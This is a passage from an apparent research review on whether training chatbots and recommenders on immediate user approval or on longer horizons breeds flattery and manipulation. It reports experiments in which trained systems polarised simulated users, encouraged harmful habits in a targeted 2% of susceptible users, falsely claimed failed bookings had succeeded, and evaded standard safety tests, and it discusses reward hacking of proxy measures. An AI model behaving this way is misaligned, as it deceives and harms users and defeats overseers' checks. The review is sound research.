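Ibrahim and colleagues found that after three weeks, people with the flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral one, by 0.19 points out of 7. This is 0.20 standard deviations, conventionally a small effect, and means that about 58% of people in the neutral group would be more satisfied than the average person in the flattering group.

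They spent no less time with others. People in the neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, but in the flattering group this gap was only 0.13 points. The narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in social satisfaction, though this kind of analysis cannot prove that it caused the difference.

The finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, because the researchers had preregistered social satisfaction as an exploratory measure, not as one of their four main outcomes. Three of those main outcomes showed no clear effect: how well people felt others understood them, how aware they were that they might be wrong, and how favourably they compared themselves with others. On the fourth, people with the flattering chatbot came closer to preferring it to friends and family as a source of advice. The conversations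 were also about questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where flattery is most likely to do harm.

When another 500 people tried flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots without knowing which was which, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. Those who did said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. This weakens the case for relying on present approval alone, because people may know which advice is useful and still choose a chatbot for another reason. A single rating cannot distinguish usefulness from other reasons for a preference.

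### Heavy use and loneliness

In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. This correlation does not prove that the chatbot harmed them, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes. Someone whose closest friend moves away halfway through the month, for example, may become lonelier and talk to the chatbot more as a result. The surveys that Ibrahim and colleagues cite, which link frequent personal conversations with AI to anxiety and depression, also show only a correlation.

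The trial did assign voices and topics at random. After adjustment for time spent, people who used a voice were slightly less lonely than people who typed, by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4, and less dependent on the chatbot. People assigned personal topics were 0.03 points lonelier than people who could talk about anything, though they were less dependent. The adjustment complicates these comparisons because the voices led people to talk for longer (about six minutes a day, compared with just over four for text). The groups are no longer strictly comparable once researchers adjust for something the treatment changed.

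Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly across the trial as a whole. Every group used a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not tell whether ChatGPT or the season caused these changes.

In all four trials, the researchers controlled how the chatbot behaved through instructions, settings or steering. None of the trials compared a model trained on immediate feedback with one trained on something else, so they can show how flattery or warmth affects people, but not why commercial chatbots flatter. The trials also used models from 2024, and newer models may flatter less often, although people probably respond to flattery in much the same way.

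### How people rate conversations that mislead them

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to classify 1.5 million conversations from ordinary use of the chatbot Claude. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team looked for *disempowerment potential*, meaning that a conversation could lead someone to believe something false, adopt a value judgment that is not really their own, or act against their values. For example, a user might repeatedly ask what to text a partner and send whatever Claude wrote.

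The most common severe risk, that of distorting someone's beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle than in those about technical work.

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. Ratings depended on whether the user had noticed a problem:

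- **False beliefs.** Where users appeared to have adopted a false belief with Claude's encouragement, ratings were above average. Most of these users still held the belief, so they had nothing to regret.
- **Regretted actions.** Where users had acted in ways that did not reflect their values, ratings were well below average. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and then complained that "it wasn't me".

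These are correlations. Sharma and colleagues did not know how the same people would have rated a different answer, and only some users give ratings. Still, the contrast supports part of the hindsight view, because people rated a conversation lower when they had seen it end badly. It also shows a limit of that view, because waiting a month would not lower the rating of someone who still believed the false story.

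The same paper contains one of the few direct tests of whether approval training encourages such behaviour. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, such as requests to decide something for the user. They generated 32 answers to each prompt and used a reward model to choose among them, much as Chai's app chose among four replies. If the reward model favoured disempowering answers, they should have made up a larger share of the chosen answers as the number of options grew, but their share barely changed.

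That reward model had learned to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers, a different standard from raw thumbs-up ratings. The result fits OpenAI's account of April 2025, in which user ratings diluted a main reward signal that had held sycophancy in check. Together, they suggest that relying heavily on the approval of the person being flattered is more dangerous than short-term judgement itself. A rater with clear standards can mark down flattery immediately. The test gives only modest support to this reading, because the prompts were artificial and the model that classified the answers was inconsistent. Anthropic's reward model also did not reduce disempowering answers, so a better short-term standard may keep training from making things worse but not improve them.

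### The diagnosis of "alignment myopia"

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google Research and Google DeepMind describe a broader problem. They define *alignment myopia* as a narrow focus on people's immediate preferences, with too little attention to later consequences. They review research on thinking and learning, relationships, emotions, and people's sense of identity and control. In each area, they find benefits that users can report at once and possible harms that build up slowly.

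A user can see straight away that a task is finished, but may not notice that they have learned less by having AI do it. Denton and colleagues cite Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) and Liu and colleagues' *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) as evidence that AI can give people a false sense of competence while weakening their skills. They also describe a year-long study of cancer specialists in which early productivity gains came with a gradual loss of expertise.

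The review also gives evidence of lasting benefits. Tutoring software from before generative AI improved learning, and newer systems may help students over time if designers make them guide students' work rather than do it for them. Rehearsing a difficult conversation with a chatbot can make someone more confident in the real one. On loneliness, the review cites De Freitas and colleagues' *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), along with research suggesting that companions can improve long-term well-being for people who already have a moderate number of social contacts. The effects seem to depend on who uses a chatbot and for what, so an average across all users could hide both benefits to some people and harms to others.

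Denton and colleagues acknowledge that current training methods are not the only cause of these risks. They argue more cautiously that behaviour aimed at satisfying people in the moment can enable the risks or make them worse. The caution is justified, because the problems in their review have at least three different sources:

- **Flattery.** A chatbot may agree too readily because agreement scored well in training. Here the case against immediate feedback is strongest.
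- **Competence.** A chatbot that simply does a task correctly can still stop someone from practising. A reward for correctness alone would produce the same result.
- **Demand.** People often ask for validation. In the conversations where Claude risked distorting someone's value judgments, users almost always sought its verdict themselves, with questions such as whether they were in the wrong. A chatbot that follows instructions may supply reassurance on request, whatever it learned from ratings.

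A longer-term reward could in principle help with all three, since it could favour a chatbot that lets a student struggle a little or that sometimes withholds reassurance. Denton and colleagues want developers to train on signals that cover whole conversations and longer periods. They also warn against relying on retention, as recommender systems mostly do. Their paper is a review that proposes no specific reward, so it does not test whether this would work.

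The hindsight shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues is still the most direct evidence for the remedy. The chatbots they compared differed only in the feedback used to train them, so the result is evidence about both the cause and the remedy, though only for simple purchases.

### An experiment on the cause and the remedy

A large chatbot company could test both claims for personal advice. It would start with one model and train four versions with the same prompts, the same algorithm and the same number of ratings:

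| Version | Feedback added to the main reward |
|---|---|
| A | None |
| B | Users' ratings straight after the conversation |
| C | The same users' ratings of the same conversations four weeks later |
| D | Immediate ratings by trained raters who did not take part in the conversation |

The company would then randomly assign new users to the versions and follow them for at least six months. A fifth group, perhaps on a waiting list, would go without the chatbot for that period, which would show whether using any version was better than using none.

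Comparing B with A tests whether training on users' immediate approval causes harm. If people liked B more than A but fared worse with it, approval training would be a cause. If B and A had the same effects, any harm would have another cause, perhaps what users ask for or the model's competence. Comparing C with B tests the remedy, because they differ only in when people gave their ratings.

Comparing C with versions A and D would help explain any success C has. If A did as well as C, the company could solve the problem by dropping immediate user ratings, without waiting four weeks for better ones. If D did as well as C, the important change would be who gives the rating. C would have to beat both to show that the delay itself helps.

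The outcomes must differ from the ratings used in training, or C would have an unfair advantage in any test that asked people for a rating after four weeks. The researchers could ask each person at the start to name a goal, such as passing an exam or resolving a dispute, and later check their progress. They could also test people's skills without AI and, with permission, ask a friend or partner how the relationship was going. They should report results separately for coding, study and personal advice, because a harm in one area could cancel out a benefit in another.

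Some users will not answer a second rating request, and those who do may be unusually pleased or annoyed, so versions B and C should learn only from people who gave both ratings. Being asked twice may also change people's ratings. To measure how much of the change comes from repetition, another group could give its second rating an hour after the first.

The trial would have to be much larger than the existing ones. A study needs about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.20 standard deviations, the size of the effect on social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found. To detect a difference of 0.05, it needs about 6,300. Training different versions on different feedback will probably change behaviour less than instructing one chatbot to flatter and another to stay neutral, so it is safer to plan for the smaller effect. Five groups would then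 require more than 31,000 people, plus replacements for those who drop out. An academic team would struggle to recruit that many, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update.

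## Whether a longer horizon leads a system to manipulate its users

Training chatbots on delayed ratings or return visits could encourage manipulation, even if it made the chatbots better. A system rewarded for what a user does next month can increase its reward by serving the user well or by making the user easier to please. People who favour longer horizons expect bad treatment to lower later rewards, while those who favour shorter ones worry about strategies that earn reward only over many steps, which MONA was designed to prevent. There are cases that support each view.

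### The original argument for myopia

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender that earns reward for predicting clicks. It can earn more by learning to predict better, or by changing its audience so that clicks are easier to predict. It can change its audience by altering people's interests or driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change in a system's inputs caused by its own outputs.

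A recommender trained with γ = 0 gets no credit for making its users easier to please later, so it should not learn to do so. Krueger and colleagues say that the incentive still exists but is *hidden* from the learner. Hiding it appeals to designers because it discourages every strategy of this kind, including ones nobody has thought of. It also leaves users free to change their minds for good reasons, because the system gets no credit for keeping their preferences fixed.

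However, setting γ to 0 does not guarantee myopia. To test this, Krueger and colleagues had a learner play a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Defecting always earns more in the current round, but cooperating raises the reward available in the next. A myopic learner should always defect, so cooperation is a sign that the learner is acting for future reward.

Ordinary learning algorithms generally passed, although Q-learning, a form of temporal-difference learning, sometimes failed. Failures became common when the researchers added *population-based training*, which runs many copies of a learner in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best. Copies that invested earlier score better when they are compared, so the selection favours investment even though each copy trains only on immediate reward. In a simulated news service, this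 selection also made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further.

The researchers tried to fix the problem by rotating the copies among separate environments, so that none could benefit from its own earlier investment. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

This result matters for chatbots trained on single-response episodes, because a company that releases whichever version brings back the most users is selecting over a longer horizon than the one used in training. Any effect would probably be smaller, because choosing among a few candidates is much weaker selection than repeatedly copying the best of a large population.

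### When changing the user pays

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) generalize the argument in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Standard reinforcement learning assumes one fixed reward function. In their model, a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* (DR-MDP), a person has a different reward function in each *cognitive state*, which covers anything that affects how the person judges an action, such as beliefs, moods and preferences. The system's actions can change this state.

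In their main example, a system can show a user called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes such material at first, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who wants more. If the system then leaves him alone, he goes back to his old views. His rewards are:

| | Show conspiracy theories | Leave Bob alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original views | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

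Recommenders usually collect feedback as they go, so each step's reward comes from Bob as he is at that step. Showing him conspiracy theories costs 100 once and then earns 100 a step:

| Steps that count | Conspiracy theories throughout | Leave Bob alone throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Influencing Bob yields a higher return when the horizon is fixed at three or more steps. With an infinite horizon and discounting, it does so at any γ above 0.55, an effective horizon of only 2.2 steps. Bob's original self would have scored the ten steps of conspiracy theories at −1,000, but the training objective uses his original preferences to score only one step.

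Theorem 1 in the paper extends this reasoning beyond Bob. It applies when:

- there are finitely many situations, and every action has a certain result;
- the user has two possible reward functions, the original and a changed one;
- the system can reach a situation in which one of its actions changes the user, and the change is permanent;
- some policy earns a higher long-run average reward from the changed user than any policy could earn without changing the user.

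Under these conditions, every optimal policy changes the user once the horizon is long enough. The cost of changing someone is paid once, while the gain recurs at every later step and eventually exceeds any fixed cost. For example, if altering a listener's tastes loses five days of listening and then gains a tenth of a day per day, it breaks even after 50 days. A recommender with a 60-day horizon would profit from it and one with a 30-day horizon would not. (Bob's case falls just outside the theorem because his change is reversible, but the arithmetic above gives the same result.)

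The result depends mostly on the last condition. The theorem does not establish how often a changed user is more rewarding than an unchanged one, or give a general figure for how long the horizon must be. It also applies to all influence, good or bad. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers in a second example, in which a digital trainer nudges a tired woman called Diana off her sofa. She resents the first nudge, but once she has exercised she is glad of it and wants more. Many people would approve of this influence and object to the influence on Bob, yet the two cases are mathematically identical. Shortening the horizon to protect Bob would therefore also remove the trainer's incentive to nudge Diana.

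### When only a short horizon favours the bad action

Another example from the same paper, clickbait, gives the opposite result. A misleading headline earns more engagement than ordinary news at first but disillusions the user, which lowers later rewards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that clickbait earns 3 and news earns 2, but a user who has just fallen for clickbait gives only 1 at the next step. A system with a one-step horizon chooses clickbait. With a two-step horizon, it starts with news, because news followed by clickbait earns 5 in total, while starting with clickbait earns 4.

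That plan ends in clickbait because its end date is fixed. In Carroll and colleagues' example, too, a system with a fixed episode shows news until the last step and then switches to clickbait, because nothing afterwards counts. A system that looks at least two steps ahead and replans at every step always shows news, because its last step never arrives. The rolling window that caused endless postponement in the growing-prize example is therefore the safer choice here. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube began to explore longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

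They identify three effects of lengthening the horizon:

- **More kinds of influence become possible.** A strategy that takes ten steps cannot earn credit in training that counts only five. Shortening the horizon removes such strategies altogether.
- **Slow influence becomes worthwhile.** Changing Bob is possible in one step, but it takes three for the gain to exceed the cost.
- **Delayed costs start to count.** The loss of trust after clickbait lowers the return only if the horizon reaches far enough to include it.

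The first two effects favour short horizons and the third favours long ones, and all three can apply to the same kind of influence. In an example from the paper's appendix, influencing the user gives a reward of −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually turning negative. Leaving the user alone gives a reward of 1 at every step. Over five steps, influence totals 4 and leaving the user alone totals 5. Influence has the higher total at every horizon from 6 to 15 steps, but at 16 steps it totals 15 and leaving the user alone totals 16. A developer who tested only very short and very long horizons would conclude that the system had no reason to influence anyone.

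Real systems can also influence users in many ways, each with its own thresholds. A recommender with a one-step horizon can learn to use clickbait but not to build a compulsive habit, which takes many visits. Lengthening the horizon may remove the incentive for clickbait but create one for habit-forming, and shortening it may do the reverse. Carroll and colleagues therefore conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence users.

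A one-step horizon does not protect Bob completely. It gives a system no reason to turn him into a conspiracy theorist, but if a friend or another website has already done so, showing him more earns 100 immediately and leaving him alone earns −100. A short horizon can also fail because of when Bob gives his rating. If he rates the first item only after it has changed his views, it scores 100 straight away, so the system is rewarded for influencing him within a single step. Ratings collected months later have the same problem, because the advice may have changed the person giving them.

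The effect of a longer horizon therefore depends partly on what users do after the system has influenced them. A longer horizon discourages the influence if those users complain or leave, as disillusioned readers do, but encourages it if they come back pleased. Engagement data cannot easily distinguish users the system has served well from users it has changed so that they are easier to satisfy.

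### Simulated recommenders that learned to change tastes

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested whether a standard learning algorithm would learn *user tampering* by itself. User tampering means changing a user's opinions to earn more engagement later. Under their definition, a system is exploiting user tampering if the same training process would have produced different recommendations in a world where recommendations cannot affect later preferences.

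Their simulated recommender used Q-learning and made 30 recommendations to each user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. Each user had a probability of clicking on each source. A "strong left" user, for instance, started at 40% for left-wing articles and 10% for the others. The simulation also included a polarisation effect, loosely based on social media research. When partisans saw an article from the opposing side, they became more likely to click on articles from their own side later, up to a probability of 75%.

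With left-wing users, the trained recommender spent most of the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked. In the second quarter it mainly recommended right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked on but which polarised them. In the second half it mostly recommended left-wing articles, which the users had become more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users and used no such strategy with centrists, whom its recommendations could not polarise. The pattern also appeared with simulated users it had not been trained on.

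A much simpler rule got about as much engagement. It recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck to whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this troubling, because training repeatedly settled on the manipulative policy although a nearly equal alternative existed. A company could use the simpler rule instead and might lose very little engagement. Kasirzadeh and Evans also propose a variation in which the part of a recommender that pursues user engagement stays short-sighted, while the parts that represent creators or society may plan ahead.

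The experiment shows that Q-learning can learn to polarise users when doing so increases its reward. It does not measure how often polarisation would increase reward with real users, because the researchers wrote that effect into the simulation. It also does not isolate the effect of the horizon, because it compares Q-learning with simple rules rather than with the same learner at a shorter horizon.

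Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared a long-horizon recommender with a myopic one in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Their simulated users' preferences could shift over ten recommendations. Users were more predictable in some regions of preference space, so a recommender could raise engagement by moving them there. The long-horizon recommender drove users strongly towards one of these regions. The myopic recommender moved them in the same direction, but less.

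The researchers then added a penalty for changing users. Defining a bad change of preference is difficult, so they defined two "safe" reference points instead. One is the user's initial preferences. The other is how preferences would have evolved if the user had received random recommendations, which stands in for having no recommender. The penalised system earns reward for choices that suit the user's current preferences and also suit both reference points. In the table, each figure is the total reward over a session:

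| Recommender | Judged by current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences after random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon system achieved the most engagement, but users as they were at the start would have got nothing from its choices. The penalty reversed the ranking of the two horizons by overall sum. Looking ahead helped the system avoid unwanted changes once those changes reduced its reward, so in this simulation the horizon was less of a problem than the reward.

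The penalised systems trained on the same measures that make up the sum, so a higher sum was to be expected. The drop in engagement is more informative. Carroll and colleagues describe it as slight, but engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is below the level of the plain myopic system. A company that had lengthened its system's horizon to increase engagement would lose the whole gain.

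No company can observe its users' preferences directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from past choices and to predict how a new recommender would shift them. A penalised recommender trained against this model's predictions did almost as well, with a sum of 15.52. The model understated the danger of the unpenalised long-horizon system trained in the same way, estimating its sum at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36, but it still ranked the penalised system higher.

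Even with better predictions, the penalty would apply to any departure from the reference points, so it would also discourage a recommender from introducing someone to a kind of music they come to love. Random recommendations are a poor stand-in for life without the recommender, because people would still choose what to read and hear.

### Manipulation within one or two turns

These recommenders had at least ten steps in which to change a user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found manipulation in conversations of only one or two turns. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and repeated the same cycle: the model talked to simulated users, the users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and an algorithm called KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) made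 well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. Language models played the users in four settings:

| Setting | Turns | Behaviour that training produced |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | 1 | Encouraging harmful habits that the user wanted to continue |
| Booking a trip, with a faulty booking tool | 2 | Claiming that the booking had worked, or putting the user off booking |
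| Advice on a risky choice | 2 | Leaving out the drawbacks, so that more users made the harmful choice |
| Political questions | 1 | Agreeing strongly with the user, however extreme the view |

The original model had behaved acceptably, apart from some of its advice on risky choices and some early sycophancy on politics. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few training cycles and grew more extreme. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, showed similar changes.

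In those first runs every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy-style conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the users in that setting into a susceptible group, who would reward harmful encouragement, and the rest, who would not. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from cues in their background information and encouraged their harmful habits, while behaving properly with the other 98%. It did this even when it was not told outright that a user was gullible.

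Such targeting is hard to find. If a model misbehaved with every susceptible user and nobody else, a reviewer who read 50 random conversations would still have a 36% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also often failed to reveal the problem. The model that targeted 2% of users scored no differently from the original model on these tests.

Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, but this did little in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. It did improve scores on standard tests, which made the model look safer than it was. They also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to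 avoid bad ratings more subtly, by talking users out of booking. For instance, it raised doubts about the weather at their destination.

The trained models' written reasoning usually justified harmful replies as being for the user's own good. A developer who searched it for openly hostile plans would rarely have found any.

This experiment is strong evidence that a short horizon is not enough to prevent manipulation. It is weaker evidence about how common manipulation would be in practice, because the researchers instructed the simulated users to reward it. They also describe the advice setting as unrealistic, because people who made the harmful choice always had a good experience and rated the chatbot more highly afterwards. They claim that a small minority of real users may give similar feedback, and that this would be enough to produce manipulation.

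They also point to research by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead human evaluators on factual and programming questions. A model usually has no information about individual paid evaluators, so it can learn only tricks that work on evaluators in general. Users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, so a model can target them individually. For chatbots with one-response episodes, who judges the responses may therefore matter more than shortening the horizon further.

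In exploratory runs with horizons of up to ten steps, Williams and colleagues found no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with horizons of one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training and expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improve. The result does not show that longer horizons are harmless, because a system trained with a better method might behave differently.

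### Evidence from real users

All of the recommender and chatbot experiments described above used simulated users whose reactions the researchers had chosen. They show that learning algorithms can find manipulative strategies at both long and short horizons if those strategies earn more reward. How often this happens with real people is not yet known.

Newer studies address parts of the question. *EvoEmo* (2025) optimised bargaining agents over whole price negotiations and found that the sellers developed manipulative tactics, such as increasing the pressure when a buyer seemed vulnerable. It argues that such probing would be impossible in a single exchange, which fits the point that long horizons allow more kinds of influence. But those sellers were designed to pursue a purely selfish goal. *CogManip* (2026) provides a benchmark for manipulative behaviour in multi-turn conversations.

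*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tests models with people in the United States, Britain and India on questions about public policy, finance and health. It measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques and, separately, whether those techniques change what people believe and do, sometimes with real stakes. Applying the same measures to models that differ only in their training horizon could directly address whether a longer horizon leads to manipulation.

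Evidence from deployed chatbots is suggestive but does not isolate the effect of the horizon. Anderson and colleagues describe a widely reported case in which a speculative late-night chat grew over several days into a story that absorbed the user, whose sleep and eating deteriorated. They attribute such cases to training on the next turn, because each reply that keeps a conversation rewarding can look good by itself. If they are right, a series of short-sighted choices can influence a user over a long period. But when Han and colleagues trained a chatbot to collect hearts from real users, the most noticeable problem was that it said goodbye too often.

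*Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes that developers turn signs of gradual harm, such as users losing skills, into rewards or limits for training. Like the penalty on preference shifts, this both lengthens the horizon and changes the reward. The 2022 simulation suggests that the combination can work if the measurements are accurate.

Recommender companies could run the most useful test at little extra risk. Spotify, YouTube and Meta have compared longer and shorter horizons on real users, but they have published results only on listening, engagement and purchases. A company could repeat the comparison and add a third group that receives unpersonalised recommendations, to show how tastes change without the system's influence. Before the trial, users would describe their interests and say which changes they would welcome. Several months later, they would choose from a neutral list outside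 the recommender.

If the long-horizon group had moved further than the others in directions its members had not wanted, that would support short horizons. If the short-horizon group had fared worse, for instance by spending more time on things its members regretted, the case for long horizons would be stronger. The company could also apply Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition by retraining the recommender in a simulation where tastes never change. Any recommendations that then disappeared would have depended on changing the user.

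To test the effect of a longer horizon, a chatbot developer could train three copies of one model, rewarding one for single replies, one for whole conversations and one for a month of conversations, with the same people judging all three. Comparing average effects would not be enough, because the harm might fall on very few users. If 2% of users were susceptible, a trial with 6,300 people per group would include only about 126 susceptible people in each. The researchers would have to identify people likely to be susceptible in advance, with their consent and close monitoring, or recruit far more people.

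## Whether distant outcomes can be measured well enough to train on

In a six-month trial, researchers have to measure users' welfare only a few times. To train a model on welfare, the developer must also work out which answers helped, across many kinds of question, before a new model replaces the current one.

Delay is the most obvious difficulty. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what experts from 15 online platforms and four universities agreed at a workshop. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and a typical experiment lasts between three days and three months. Waiting a year for a result would rarely be practical.

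Users' reports of their welfare are also sparse and noisy. Many users will ignore a survey, and the answers of those who respond will reflect everything else in their lives as well as the AI. For example, a new model might raise people's later scores by 0.05 standard deviations, a small effect that a very large trial could detect. If half the users had the new model, which model a user had would explain about 0.06% of the variation in scores.

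The remaining variation comes from jobs, illnesses, friends and luck, so it is hard to attribute an outcome to anything a chatbot did. Random assignment solves this problem for whole versions of a model, but not for single answers. Anderson and colleagues warn that training then drifts towards whatever signal is plentiful, such as engagement.

A company that wants to know whether its marriage advice worked has to ask users about their marriages. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that these follow-ups could encourage intrusive data collection, so they propose making them opt-in and minimal. These limits protect users but make their reports sparser and less representative.

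### Predicting a late outcome from early ones

The *surrogate index* deals with delay by predicting a late outcome from several early ones. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines data from an experiment, which records who received a treatment and what happened soon afterwards, with older records, which contain early and late outcomes but not the treatment.

The researchers use the older records to fit a model that predicts the late outcome $Y$ from the early outcomes $S$ and a person's background $X$. This prediction, $\mu(s,x)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid S=s,X=x]$, is the index. They calculate it for everyone in the experiment, and the average difference between the treated and untreated groups is the estimated long-run effect. In a randomised experiment with a linear model, the estimate is

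$$\hat\tau=\sum_j \gamma_j\,\tau_j ,$$

where $\tau_j$ is the treatment's effect on early outcome $j$ and $\gamma_j$ is that outcome's coefficient in the older records (not a discount factor). For example, suppose smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 3 points and reading scores by 2. If each point goes with a rise in the graduation rate of 0.4 and 0.5 percentage points respectively, the predicted gain is 2.2 points.

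The method needs three conditions:

- **Unconfoundedness.** Nothing hidden influences both who receives the treatment and how they fare. Random assignment guarantees this.
- **Surrogacy.** The treatment affects the late outcome only through the early ones. Once the early outcomes and a person's background are known, knowing who was treated adds no information about the late outcome.
- **Comparability.** Early outcomes predict the late one equally well in the older records and in the experiment.

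Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, 4,405 people were in the programme and 1,040 were in a control group, and researchers followed both for 36 quarters. The programme raised average employment over those nine years by 6.4 percentage points. The team tried to estimate that effect from only the first few quarters. Data on 13,725 people at three other sites served as the older records.

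| Quarters of Riverside data used | Effect observed so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The programme's effect was large at first and then faded, so assuming the early effect would last would have given an estimate nearly twice the true figure. With six quarters of data, the index's estimate was close to the true figure. The test was fairly demanding because Riverside pushed people to take any job while the other sites concentrated on training, but it was also easy in that the first six quarters of employment make up a sixth of the outcome being predicted.

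The method has also worked for revenue. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable after the first month from estimates based on actual revenue over 18 months. A targeting policy trained directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing policy.

### When a flattering model breaks the prediction

Suppose a chatbot company's records show that each extra weekly session goes with a score 0.1 higher on a later welfare scale. A new, more flattering model adds two sessions a week, so the index predicts a gain of 0.2. But flattery also harms people directly, perhaps by encouraging them to prolong quarrels, and this lowers their welfare by 0.5. The true effect is

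$$\underbrace{0.1\times 2}_{\text{through sessions}}\;-\;\underbrace{0.5}_{\text{direct harm}}\;=\;-0.3 .$$

The index has the wrong sign because the harm does not act through the number of sessions. Statisticians call it the *surrogate paradox* when a treatment improves the early measure but worsens the late outcome.

Even the estimate of −0.3 is right only if extra sessions do people good. If people with more free time both use the chatbot more and feel better, but the sessions themselves do nothing, the true effect would be −0.5. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such hidden common causes lead the index to overestimate long-run effects, and *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) extends the method to cases where they are present.

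Adding more early measures can correct the prediction in this example. If the flattering model harms users by reducing their contact with friends, the company could add that contact to the index. Suppose the model leads users to meet friends one less time a week, and each weekly meeting is associated with an extra 0.5 points on the welfare scale. The index then predicts a change of 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, which is correct. But the company has to think of the right measure beforehand and ask users about it.

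It also can't confirm from the two data sets that its measures are sufficient. Athey and colleagues prove that the conditions have no testable consequences when no data set contains both the treatment and the late outcome. They also show that if comparability holds and the direct effect is between $-c$ and $c$, the true effect lies within $c$ of the prediction. With $c=0.5$, the flattering model's effect could be anywhere from −0.3 to +0.7, so the bound doesn't help in deciding whether to release it. Without a limit on the outcome or the direct effect, the data don't rule out any value of the true effect.

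Training makes the problem worse, because using an index as a reward encourages reward hacking. Athey and colleagues compare the danger to teaching to the test. In one of their examples, a shop learns from informative advertisements that clicks predict purchases, then applies that rule to clickbait. The workshop participants described a similar case, in which a team finds that engagement on day 7 predicts engagement on day 60 and starts sending notifications every seven days. Day-7 engagement rises but no longer predicts day-60 engagement.

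### How often early results mislead platforms

Sigerson and colleagues give reasons to worry less about relying on short experiments. Most workshop participants thought that effects rarely change sign between a short experiment and a long one. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases. Participants also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate for a long-term outcome, its early value.

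The exceptions are more relevant to flattery than the rule. Reversals occurred mainly with changes to content quality, pricing, and aggressive charging in games. When Facebook removed several quality measures from its ranking for a random group of users, they were more active after a month, with about 0.4% more posts shown, but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but above the comparison group's by three months.

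Workshop participants preferred surrogates learned from past experiments to those learned from ordinary records, because heavy users differ from light users in many ways. In a 21-month experiment on advertising at Pandora, a music service, several methods based on ordinary records gave biased estimates, sometimes with the wrong sign. However, few companies have enough long experiments to learn from, and they tend to stop the worst changes early, so there is little evidence about the later effects of harmful changes. The participants concluded that no other method can replace a well-run long experiment.

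All of this concerns use and revenue, so the 95% agreement at Netflix is no guide to users' later welfare.

### How Google measured users' changing attention to ads

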